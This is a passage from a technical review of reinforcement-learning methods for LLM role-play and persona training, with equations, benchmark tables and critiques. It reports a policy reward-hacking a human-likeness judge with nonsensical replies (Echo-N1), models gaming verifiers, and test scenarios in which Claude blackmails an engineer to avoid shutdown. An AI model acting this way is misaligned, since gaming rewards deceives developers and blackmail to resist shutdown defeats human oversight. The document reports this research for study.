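Here $m_{g,k}$ and $s_{g,k}$ are the running mean and standard deviation of that reward for characters in group $g$, and $w_k$ is a fixed weight. Each of the seven groups contains characters with similar profiles.

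Suppose one reply has the right label and an overlap of 0.2, and another has the wrong label and an overlap of 0.3. The label reward has a weight of 0.4 and the overlap reward a weight of 0.2. Without rescaling, the label gives the first reply an advantage of 0.4 and the overlap gives the second an advantage of only 0.02, so the overlap hardly matters. If the rewards' standard deviations are 0.5 for the label and 0.05 for the overlap, dividing by them changes these advantages to 0.8 and 0.4, and both rewards influence training.

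Tang and colleagues argue instead that without the rescaling, easy characters would dominate training. But GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, which all come from the same character, so subtracting the group's mean changes nothing. GRPO also divides by the spread of the total rewards, which already puts easy and hard characters on a similar scale. The rescaling mainly changes the balance between the types of reward.

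### Training and testing on the same benchmark

On CharacterBench, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 3.726 untrained, 3.589 after SFT and 3.832 after Character-R1. Tang and colleagues split two of the benchmark's 11 dimensions into separate scores for the character and the user, making 13. More than three-quarters of the net gain comes from memory, factual accuracy and staying within the character's knowledge. The improvement in staying within the character's knowledge contrasts with the result for RAIDEN-R1.

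In Tang and colleagues' table, four of Qwen's scores fell: human-likeness (3.120 to 3.030), consistency of the character's own attributes (4.631 to 4.544), empathy (3.097 to 3.072) and, by a negligible amount, engagement. For Qwen, the drop in human-likeness contradicts their claim that the method makes replies more human-like. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B, human-likeness rose slightly, but engagement fell from 3.320 to 2.970.

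The 650 training samples and their correct labels came from CharacterBench itself. Many CharacterBench questions are designed to test a particular dimension, and the ten focus labels correspond to those dimensions. A model that learns to choose the right label is therefore learning to recognise which dimension a question tests. This skill is useful in a test but may be less useful in ordinary conversation.

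Tang and colleagues present "fresh cream fruit cake" as a detail that the model retrieved from the character's backstory, but the phrase is in the reference reply, not in the profile or conversation they print. The model may have guessed it, since another model also guessed "fruit cake", or it may have learned the phrase from the reference reward in training.

SocialBench is a better test of generalisation because none of the training data came from it. Qwen's average rose from 0.727 to 0.769, compared with 0.742 after SFT. Its scores rose from 0.752 to 0.841 on memory and from 0.870 to 0.930 on detecting humour and sarcasm. Llama's average rose less, from 0.633 to 0.645. Understanding of a speaker's psychological state improved in Qwen (0.308 to 0.433) but got worse in Llama (0.354 to 0.267), which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' claim that the model has learned a universal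 way of thinking for role-play.

### Using the author's own line

When a character comes from a novel, the author has already written one good reply. *CogDual* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses that reply to judge the reasoning that precedes the model's own reply. The model first describes the situation, including how the other characters are behaving and what they feel and want. It then describes its own character's memories, feelings, intentions and strategy.

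The main reward measures how much this reasoning $c$ helps to predict the author's line $d$ in context $x$:

$$R_{\text{ICLG}} = \left(\frac{\pi(d \mid x, c)}{\pi(d \mid x)}\right)^{1/|d|}$$

The exponent averages over the line's $|d|$ tokens, so long and short lines are comparable. Suppose the model gives a line's three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 without the reasoning, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 with it. The line's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, a factor of 4, and the reward is the cube root of 4, about 1.59. A value below 1 means that the reasoning made the author's line less likely. This reward needs no judge and no labels for the reasoning. But reasoning that simply drafted a likely line would also score well, without any insight into the character.

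A second reward converts the model's reply and the author's line into vectors and measures their similarity, so a reply can earn credit for the same meaning in different words. The final version gives the first reward a weight of 70% and the second 30%.

On CoSER, with GPT-4o as judge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.85 untrained, 55.44 after SFT on reasoning examples and 56.97 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain therefore came from SFT, the opposite of RAIDEN-R1's result with a cold start. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove examples whose reasoning didn't fit the character or the scene. Another is that their untrained Llama role-played much worse on CoSER than Wang and colleagues' Qwen did on RAIDEN, so it had more room to improve.

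The gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the two rewards are weighted. Liu and colleagues tried five weightings, and three scored below SFT. An equal split scored 53.52, while the 70–30 split they chose scored 56.97. They chose that split using the same benchmark results, so the final score is somewhat inflated.

GPT-4o also scored the reinforced model five points higher than the SFT model for character fidelity, but human judges didn't see this improvement. Five people who knew the books read five models' replies to 50 scenes and chose the best. For character fidelity, they preferred the SFT model in 31.6% of cases and the reinforced one in 28.0%, a difference of only nine votes out of 250. Over all four qualities, the reinforced model was slightly ahead, at 31.1% to 29.8%.

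The transfer results have a similar problem. On LifeChoice, the reinforced Llama scores 74.15% in the paper's main results and 78.77% in its comparison of weightings, apparently for the same settings. Its gain over the SFT model's 73.38% is therefore either 0.77 or 5.39 points. On CroSS-MR, Liu and colleagues report 30.15% for the untrained Llama, while Feng and colleagues measured 56.63% for the same model. The test procedures may have differed, but an improvement over such a low baseline proves little. The Qwen result is more believable because the two papers' baselines nearly agree. CogDual raised Qwen2.5 7B from 54.16% to 59.66% with SFT and 60.79% with reinforcement learning. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a general instruction to reason step by step cut the same model's score from 56.40% to 41.80%.

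### Is it reasoning in character or a learned format?

Character-R1's focus reward rises quickly at the start of training and then levels off, which Tang and colleagues describe as rapid adoption of the reasoning format. Learning to choose among ten labels is a much smaller achievement than learning to think like a character. In one example, a user asks a sweet-potato seller in Ho Chi Minh City why she has no time to travel, and the model declares six of the ten labels before replying with a single plain sentence. Tang and colleagues don't explain how the reward treats several labels at once. If one correct label among six is enough to earn it, the model can easily raise its score by declaring more labels.

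Models do find such shortcuts in other fields. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that, when trained on reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, learned to pass the automatic check without doing the reasoning it was supposed to verify.

An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and train again, shows how much each of Character-R1's rewards contributed. These are the CharacterBench scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

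| Version | Average | Memory | Factual accuracy | Empathy | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.726 | 3.938 | 2.356 | 3.097 | 3.120 |
| Full Character-R1 | 3.832 | 4.444 | 2.688 | 3.072 | 3.030 |
| Without focus rewards | 3.777 | 4.225 | 2.419 | 3.147 | 2.965 |
| Without reference reward | 3.774 | 4.244 | 2.300 | 3.185 | 2.845 |
| Without rescaling | 3.804 | 4.294 | 2.556 | 3.122 | 2.920 |

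Without the focus rewards, the model loses about half of its average gain and most of its gain in factual accuracy. But it keeps more than half of its gain in memory, and its empathy score goes up. The reference reward, which only compares wording, contributes just as much to the average gain.

The ablation doesn't show why the focus rewards help. Choosing the right focus may guide the reply, or mentioning anything from the profile before replying may be enough. Training with shuffled labels would separate these explanations. If the model still improved just as much, the choice of focus wouldn't matter.

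Tang and colleagues also found that the model's internal activations for emotion, empathy and safety formed separate clusters after training. A model that has to output these labels must distinguish them internally, so the clusters don't show that the label influences what the character says.

CogDual offers better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. Liu and colleagues had the model reason in a fixed order, first about the situation and then about the character's own state. For comparison, they trained another model on the same number of examples with free-form reasoning about the character. On CoSER, Llama scored 55.44 with the structured reasoning and 52.20 with the free-form reasoning, while Qwen scored 55.51 and 51.48. When they removed the part about the situation, the model did best on the two tests of a character's motives and choices but worse on full scenes, where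 it has to respond to other people. Learning a format by rote wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

In RAIDEN-R1, GRPO led the model to reason in the first person without any examples to copy, while comparison models began by noting that they had a role to play. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of greater role-awareness. But the cold-start examples were also in the first person, and they made the model worse, so first-person reasoning isn't enough. The reply also doesn't always match the reasoning. In one case, the trained model identified a user's mistake while reasoning but didn't correct it in its answer. *CRPO* (2026), which proposes another training method for role-play, reasonably says that RAIDEN-R1, Character-R1 and several similar projects have achieved role-aware reasoning only "preliminarily".

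A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning after the model has written it and check whether the reply changes to match. For example, someone could replace the villainous cake's focus on "knowledge" with "emotion", or swap its private thoughts for those of a kinder character. If the reply stayed the same, that would suggest the stated reasoning doesn't affect it. None of the three projects reports such an experiment.

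## Why do trained characters become generic as their reward rises?

Reinforcement learning can improve a role-playing agent's overall score while making its character less recognisable. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and tested it on CoSER, a benchmark whose judge deducts points for flaws in a long scene. The average score rose from 41.31 to 45.82, and human-likeness rose from 33.15 to 42.52. But character fidelity, which measures how well the model portrays the particular character, fell from 37.42 to 34.45.

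During training, Xu and colleagues kept seeing stock gestures, thoughts and lines that would suit many characters, even as the reward rose. The untrained model wrote a similarly generic reply for Dr Selene Orrick, a character who studies alien rock formations and speaks in short, precise phrases. As she enters an underground hall, she looks around, notices the air getting colder and tells her companions to stay close. Any cautious expedition leader could have said this, though nothing in the reply is wrong.

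Apart from a format check, the reward came from an LLM judge, Qwen3 30B. It rated each reply on its language, its consistency with the character, its response to the other speaker and its contribution to the story. A fluent stock reply can score well on every criterion except consistency. The judge's prompt included an instruction to mark down generic content, so careless prompting doesn't fully explain the problem.

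GRPO then gives every token in a reply the same advantage. If Selene's reply "Stay close. Hexagonal grid. Not geological" scores well, training reinforces all three phrases equally. But "Stay close" can also appear in good replies by a ship's captain or a bodyguard, while "hexagonal grid" rarely fits other characters. Over thousands of characters, a stock phrase like "Stay close" therefore gets far more reinforcement.

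Equal credit can't cause the problem by itself. If "Stay close" appeared equally often in replies that scored well and badly, the increases and decreases in its probability would roughly cancel out. Its probability rises only if replies containing it tend to score higher, which depends on the judge. Results from other algorithms also suggest that the reward contributes. Xu and colleagues used the same reward with three alternatives to GRPO (CPO, GSPO and DAPO), and fidelity ended at 28.73, 32.18 and 37.19 respectively, all below the starting level, though the last only slightly.

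GRPO's effect varies by model and benchmark. It also lowered fidelity slightly in Qwen3 4B, from 35.72 to 34.64, but raised it in Llama 3.1 8B from 30.22 to 35.08. On another benchmark, CharacterEval, the Qwen2.5 model that lost fidelity on CoSER improved its average over five measures of character consistency from 2.83 to 3.20.

The GRPO models also differed from the untrained models in response format. They used Psy-CoT, reasoning about the situation, then the character's feelings, then what the character would do, while the untrained models replied directly. Part of the gain or loss in fidelity may therefore come from the reasoning format rather than the training.

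### Comparing a character with its own past

*CRPO* points out that GRPO's baseline can also reinforce generic replies. Suppose a model writes four replies as Selene, all out of character, and they earn style rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. These are the same rewards Alex's replies earned in the earlier GRPO example, so the best reply again gets an advantage of +1.41. Training makes that reply more probable, even though it doesn't sound like Selene.

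CRPO instead compares each style reward with the character's own history. It keeps moving averages of the style rewards Selene's replies have received and of how much those rewards vary. If her mean is 0.7 and her standard deviation is 0.1, the four replies get advantages of −5, −3, −3 and −1, so training now discourages all of them, but the best one least.

Only style uses this baseline. The method handles task rewards in a separate stream and still compares them within the group, because some questions are harder than others and a mediocre answer may be the best available. The final advantage is a weighted sum, with 55% for the task and 45% for style in the reported settings. A good answer can therefore make up for poor style. If the reply with a style reward of 0.6 also had a task advantage of +1.41, its total would be

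$$0.55 \times 1.41 - 0.45 \times 1 \approx 0.33$$

and training would still reinforce it.

The historical baseline also moves with the model. If the portrayal of Selene gradually worsens, her average falls too, and a reply that would once have counted as poor can count as better than average.

CRPO also adjusts its updates using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The method has the model write a second reply without the character instructions, and then compares the two replies' probabilities under the full prompt:

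$$p = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x) + \pi(y_{\text{generic}}\mid x)}, \qquad \hat A = A\,\big(1 - \gamma H(p)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the character's reply, $H$ is the entropy and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If both replies are equally likely, the model hardly distinguishes the character from its generic self. The entropy is then at its maximum of 0.69, and the update shrinks. The paper calls this a safety valve, but it lists a setting of only 0.02 for entropy suppression. If that setting is $\gamma$, the adjustment never removes more than 1.4% of the advantage.

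Another adjustment lets the policy move further from the reference model when the character is complicated. The target KL divergence increases with the average entropy of the character's data. If a character's data has 1.5 times the usual entropy, the target would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, provided the limits on the adjustment allow it. A controller raises the KL penalty when the policy's divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

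CRPO also adds the reply without a persona to the group as a negative sample. Its low style reward should give it a negative advantage, so training pushes the model away from its generic voice. But the extra reply also lowers the group's average reward. If it scored 0.1 alongside Selene's four replies, the average would fall from 0.4 to 0.34. The reply with a reward of 0.6 would then get an advantage of +1.49, and the two with 0.4 would get +0.34 each, so training would reinforce three out-of-character replies.

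The paper describes comparing the style rewards with the character's historical baseline, then normalising them within the group. Taken literally, the second step cancels the first. The historical comparison subtracts one number from every reward and divides by another, which doesn't change how the replies compare with each other, so normalising within the group removes its effect. The best reply's −1 would turn back into +1.49. The experiments may have used a different version from the one in the text.

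### More consistent but less human

For its rewards, CRPO reuses the declared focus and the reference reply that Tang and colleagues introduced in Character-R1. No LLM judge scores the replies during training, so a judge's liking for stock phrases can't explain any loss of character here. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 650 examples from CharacterBench and tested it on the same benchmark:

| Version | Average | Character's own attributes | Human-likeness | Engagement |
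|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.701 | 4.556 | 3.445 | 3.270 |
| GRPO | 3.829 | 4.194 | 3.405 | 3.295 |
| CRPO | 4.043 | 4.994 | 3.300 | 3.130 |
| CRPO without separate streams | 3.811 | 4.294 | 3.010 | 2.915 |
| CRPO without entropy adjustments | 3.962 | 4.969 | 3.015 | 3.110 |
| CRPO without the generic reply | 3.942 | 4.994 | 3.215 | 3.025 |

GRPO again raised the average score while the model became less faithful to the character's own attributes. CRPO reversed that loss and brought the score close to the maximum of 5. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO instead raised the score for these attributes from 4.606 to 4.813. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between Qwen and Llama in their CoSER results. The difference may depend on how the models behaved before this training, but neither paper explains it.

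The separate reward streams matter most. Without them, CRPO's average falls slightly below GRPO's, even though its other two parts remain. This result doesn't show whether the historical baseline works, because separating the two rewards may help with any baseline. GDPO, a competing algorithm in the paper, also separates rewards but has no character history. It averaged 3.860, which suggests that separation alone isn't enough, though GDPO differs from CRPO in other ways too.

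The entropy adjustments add less, 0.081 points, as does the generic reply, 0.101 points. The settings list a single random seed, so differences of this size may partly be due to chance. Adding more than one generic reply to the group did not help further.

Despite these gains, CRPO scored lower than GRPO, PPO and the untrained model on both human-likeness and engagement. The text of the paper incorrectly claims a substantial lead over GRPO and PPO in believability, which combines the two measures. In Llama, engagement dropped even more, from 3.320 to 2.785. The trained characters rarely get their own attributes wrong, but they are less convincing as people and less interesting to talk to. Shea and Yu's chatbot had the same problem when it played a Catholic nurse and brought every topic back to her profile.

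Four graduate students compared CRPO with other models in 100 sessions without knowing which model was which. One model beat another only if it was better in both knowledge and style, and CRPO came out ahead. The raters agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.64). However, each conversation lasted just four turns, which is hardly enough to notice that a character repeats itself. The criterion also left out human-likeness and engagement, where the benchmark had shown losses.

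CRPO's improvement carried over to SocialBench, which wasn't part of the training. Qwen's average there rose from 0.769 to 0.802 with CRPO, compared with 0.776 with GRPO.

### Giving more weight to words that depend on the profile

Xu and colleagues address the equal credit that GRPO gives to every token. Their method, Role-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), keeps the judge and the group baseline but changes how strongly each token affects the update. To find out which tokens depend on the character, it calculates the model's next-token probabilities twice, with and without the profile, after the same preceding text. The difference in entropy is

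$$s_t = H(p_t^{\text{without}}) - H(p_t^{\text{with}}), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. A positive value means that the profile makes the model more certain, as it might just before a catchphrase. A negative value means that the profile opens up more possibilities. RAPO treats both as signs that the character matters at this point, and a value near zero as a sign that it doesn't.

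If the difference is below a threshold in either direction, the token keeps a weight of 1. Otherwise its weight is

$$w_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \min(\lambda |s_t|,\, \mu_+) & \text{if the reply's advantage is zero or positive} \\ 1 - \min(\lambda |s_t|,\, \mu_-) & \text{if it is negative} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a scale and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are caps. Suppose a token's entropy is 2.0 without the profile and 0.8 with it, a difference of 1.2. With an illustrative scale of 0.5 and both caps at 0.5, the scaled difference is 0.6 and the caps limit it to 0.5. The token gets a weight of 1.5 in a good reply and 0.5 in a bad one. Training therefore learns more from the character's distinctive choices when they succeed, and penalises them less when they fail.

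The real settings change the weights much less. With a scale of 1.0 and caps of 0.2 and 0.1, the same token gets a weight of 1.2 in a good reply and 0.9 in a bad one. Because the threshold is also 0.1, every token that passes it in a bad reply reaches the cap and gets exactly 0.9. About half of the tokens passed the threshold in a sample of replies from a model trained with GRPO, so RAPO works more as a modest adjustment to half of the text than as a fine measure of character.

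Entropy also misses some of the most important words. Suppose the model completes "I grew up in" with "Oregon" 90% of the time when it lacks the profile, and with "Wisconsin" 90% of the time when it has the profile. If the remaining probability is spread in the same way, the entropy difference is zero, even though the profile has changed the most likely answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss such shifts.

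The weight also applies to a position in the reply, whatever token the model chooses there. If the profile makes the model uncertain whether to use a catchphrase or a stock phrase, and it picks the stock phrase, that phrase gets the extra weight. If Selene gives the wrong profession at a point where the profile matters, the mistake gets the lighter penalty.

### How much fidelity came back

RAPO had the best CoSER average of the methods that Xu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, at 47.74 for Qwen2.5 7B. Its character fidelity was less impressive:

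| Model | Untrained | GRPO | RAPO | SFT on CoSER data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.42 | 34.45 | 37.50 | 45.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.72 | 34.64 | 39.32 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.22 | 35.08 | 33.99 | 42.82 |

For Qwen2.5, RAPO only restored the fidelity that GRPO had lost. For Qwen3, fidelity ended 3.6 points above the starting level, but for Llama, RAPO did worse than GRPO. The CharacterEval results don't clearly support RAPO either. Xu and colleagues highlight Qwen2.5's score for in-character behaviour, which was 3.81 with RAPO and 2.74 with GRPO. But GRPO scored higher on in-character speech (3.70 compared with 3.09) and slightly higher on the five measures of character consistency taken together.

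SFT on CoSER's own training data produced far higher fidelity on the CoSER benchmark. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the SFT model did worse than the untrained one on the other two benchmarks. Their concern is reasonable, but the RAPO model had also seen similar material, since 25,000 of its 30,000 training examples came from a dataset that other researchers had built from CoSER dialogues. The SFT result at least shows that a 7B model can portray these characters much more faithfully than it did after either form of reinforcement learning.

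RAPO's clearest effect is on variety. The entropy of the model's output fell steadily with GRPO, making its word choice more predictable, but rose from about 1.3 to 2.0 with RAPO and then levelled off. The lighter penalty in bad replies seems to be responsible, because entropy declined again when Xu and colleagues removed the lighter penalty, and fell to 0.6 when they made the penalty heavier. It is less clear whether the profile contributes. Giving the same weights to a random half of the tokens would show whether lighter penalties alone are enough.

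Five PhD students compared scenes played by different versions of the three models. They preferred RAPO to the untrained version in 70% of cases and to the other reinforcement learning methods in 55–60%, possibly because of its greater variety. They judged the scenes overall, including language and storytelling, so these figures don't show that the characters were more faithful.

After RAPO training, the model playing Selene no longer tells everyone to stay close. Instead, it has her narrow her amber eyes, touch the scar on her nose, and report a hexagonal grid that can't be geological. This makes her more recognisable, but working two details of her appearance into one gesture could also become a habit. Mentioning her scar in every scene would be little better than always having her scan the environment.

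### When the policy fools the judge

Changing the optimiser can't help much when the judge scores bad replies above good ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a companion chatbot to sound less like a machine. Their reward was a general-purpose language model's judgement of whether each reply came from a human. The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange replies that the judge classified as human.

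Zhang and colleagues collected these replies to test other judges. People found them easy to recognise, but Gemini 2.5 Pro classified only 12.5% correctly, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%. On an ordinary test set the three models scored between 42% and 51%, no better than guessing if human and machine replies were equally common. Newer models may do better, but training would also push a policy towards replies that they misjudge.

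The researchers then trained two judges of their own. One received only the reply and the other also received the conversation.

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Replies that had fooled a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 90.83% | 90.6% |
| Reply and conversation | 89.45% | 31.3% |

The first judge has clearly better figures, but using it in training led to severe reward hacking. The policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that made no sense in the conversation, which the judge couldn't detect without seeing the conversation. Only the second judge was usable, even though it missed most of the earlier tricks. A fixed set of test replies can't represent the new replies that a policy will find, so a judge also needs testing in an actual training run.

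The finished chatbot's replies beat those of the original Qwen3 32B in 79.9% of comparisons by an LLM judge. But on the company's own test of persona consistency, memory and common sense, the score fell from 45.45% for the original to 29.09% after SFT, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 34.55%. As with CRPO, one part of the portrayal improved while another got worse. Here, the chatbot spoke more naturally but had a weaker grasp of the facts.

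### Building a judge that is harder to fool

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose dataset supplied most of RAPO's training examples, concentrates on the reward. It points out that a policy can get a good rating from a judge through superficial features such as length or emotional words. Its reward model chooses principles that suit the scene, analyses two replies against them, and then picks the better one or declares a tie.

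The principles came from a language model, which analysed 300,000 simulated comparisons and produced 36,373 different principles. Clustering reduced these to 140, and experts reduced them to 51. To make shortcuts less useful, Du and colleagues balanced the order of the replies in the training data, added pairs with contrasting lengths and varied the format of the judgements. They also hid the model's planning from the judge, so that a persuasive plan can't improve the judgement of a dull reply. The judge sees only what the character thinks, does and says.

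During reinforcement learning, the policy's reply is compared with one from the frozen SFT model. A win earns +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose all four of Selene's out-of-character replies lose to the frozen reply. They all get −1, and if GRPO then compared them, each would have an advantage of zero, so the least bad reply would no longer be reinforced just for being better than the other three. The frozen model also can't get worse along with the policy, as CRPO's moving average can.

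This reward still depends on its training labels, which came from a language model and matched the expert consensus in 80.5% of the cases that Du and colleagues checked. If the labelling errors consistently favour some kind of stock phrase, the judge can learn to favour it too, and replies that use it will beat the frozen reply. The complete method improved Qwen3 32B's CoSER score by 30.26%, but it also included SFT on new reasoning data, so this figure doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution.

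### What a better optimiser can repair

A better optimiser can correct some errors in how training uses a reward. It can avoid reinforcing the best of several bad replies, stop an easy reward from outweighing a harder one, and keep the model from settling on a few phrases too early. CRPO's results show that these corrections can greatly improve how well a character matches its profile.

Neither CRPO nor RAPO can make a poor judge score the right reply higher. Suppose the judge gives Selene's stock line 0.6 and her distinctive one 0.4. CRPO's historical baseline may turn both advantages negative, but it still discourages the distinctive line more. RAPO's weights are always positive, so they change the size of each update but not its direction. If the distinctive line has a negative advantage, RAPO still makes it less likely, with an update about 90% as strong as usual.

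A higher reward is therefore weak evidence that such a method works. RAPO earned the highest reward in Xu and colleagues' comparison, yet Qwen2.5 ended with the same fidelity it started with. A developer who followed only the reward or the CoSER average would have seen steady improvement under GRPO as well. Detecting the loss of fidelity required a separate score, which a developer would need to check during training, while an earlier version of the model is still available.

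## Can a persona be trained into the assistant itself?

Developers can train a persona into the assistant, and it holds up better than one assigned by a prompt. The training also has unintended effects on other traits, and later reinforcement learning can work against the persona.

The reinforcement learning in the earlier experiments mostly taught models to play characters described in a prompt. Character training instead changes the assistant persona itself. Lu and colleagues explain that a base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training then teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant. Because character training alters that character in the weights, the new persona doesn't depend on a system prompt, and a software fault like the one that turned Paul back into Claude can't remove it.

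### What the laboratories say they train

Anthropic bases Claude's character training on a constitution, a long document about the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Claude models use the constitution to write training data for later versions, including text that explains it, conversations where it is relevant, replies that follow it, and rankings of possible replies.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* mostly gives reasons instead of rules, because the company believes that training even a narrow behaviour often changes the model's general picture of itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even when it didn't help the user might learn more generally that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

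*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on the reasons for good behaviour reduces misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies, 85 million tokens, brought it to about 1%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user rather than the assistant faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well.

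The same model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have been partly specific to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. It states that OpenAI trains its models to follow these principles, but that released models don't yet fully do so. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says it leaves out the exact training recipe for any given behaviour. OpenAI adds that personality and safety limits often need different techniques, but doesn't name the ones it uses for personality.

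Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published full details of how it trained a released model's character, such as the proportions of each kind of data or the rewards used. Kutasov and colleagues give more detail than most, but mostly about experiments on older models. So outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's or ChatGPT's character comes from reinforcement learning and how much from imitation.

### An open version of character training

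Because the companies keep these details private, Maiya and colleagues built and published their own method. They applied it to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and 11 personas, including humorous, poetic, loving, sycophantic and malevolent ones.

The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous assistant's constitution, for example, includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter."

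The next stage, distillation, transfers the persona from a larger model to the one in training. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the constitution in its system prompt, and its reasoning starts with a prewritten sentence about expressing the constitution's traits. The student answers the same questions without either, and DPO trains it to prefer the teacher's replies to its own. The training pairs omit the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, so the student learns to answer ordinary questions in character without being told to.

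In the last stage, introspection, the student produces more training data about its new character. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, writing texts such as a letter to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts teaches details that the constitution doesn't mention. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

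Training changed the manner of a reply more than its content. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama replies only that it can't help. The sarcastic version also declines to name a seller, but adds that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

### What online training might add

This method is preference optimisation followed by SFT, without online reinforcement learning. The model writes the introspective transcripts itself, but SFT also trains it to repeat any mistakes in them, such as the invented meaning of Llama's name. In the DPO stage, the preferred and rejected replies come from different models, so the student may also pick up GLM vocabulary and habits unrelated to the persona.

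An online reward could grade each new reply on whether the trait suits the situation, for instance by penalising a sarcastic assistant for mocking someone who is grieving. Maiya and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible replacement for the DPO stage. But reinforcement learning would bring back the problem of generic characters, since a judge that favours visible humour would reward a joke in every sentence.

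Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried an approach that trains on the model's current replies but needs no judge. The student answers without the constitution, and a frozen copy of the same model, which has the constitution $c$ in its prompt, calculates how probable it finds each token. Training reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x, c)\big)$$

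so that the student learns to behave without the constitution as the teacher does with it.

The trait was a moderate aversion to risk. The ideal agent values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 instead, but it prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. All four models showed the trait when the constitution was in their prompt. After training, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted teachers on the main benchmark, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The Qwen models did better when the researchers changed the format of the questions, and the best of them beat their teachers.

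The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, so it had learned to be risk-averse but not by how much. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which the researchers hadn't intended. Statements of identity in the constitution, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures for handling a risky decision, which supports Maiya and colleagues' choice of format.

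Full online reinforcement learning has had mixed results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution, then with SFT, and finally with GRPO, using an LLM judge to check replies against the constitution. The final models nearly always expressed the constitution's preferences, including a taste for certain cheeses. The first two stages also made the models lie less on a test of factual honesty, but most of that gain disappeared after GRPO.

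### Does the persona go deeper than an act?

Models' descriptions of their own personality are a poor guide to how they behave, so Maiya and colleagues tested their models' behaviour directly. A system prompt offered two traits, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. A judge inferred the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, so a trait earned more points for being chosen over a highly rated one.

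Before training, the average rank correlation between the three models' trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order. After training with the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87. Traits opposed to the constitution also scored lower after training, although the constitution lists only desired traits.

Some of the agreement among the three models may reflect GLM 4.5 Air's version of a loving assistant, because all three had learned from that model and it also judged their choices. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend checks by human raters and other judges.

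The researchers also tried to make the models drop their personas. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 questions, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written the reply. Models given a persona through a prompt often reverted to the generic assistant. Personas created by activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average, and the introspection stage made them easier still to recognise.

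In another test, the trained model was asked to "tell me more" after an ordinary reply from the untrained model. The first two rows of the table give the F1 score for how well the classifier recognised the persona in the trained model's reply. F1 combines how often the classifier's label is right with what share of a persona's replies it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's reply more coherent than the alternative.

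| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompted persona | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steered persona | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

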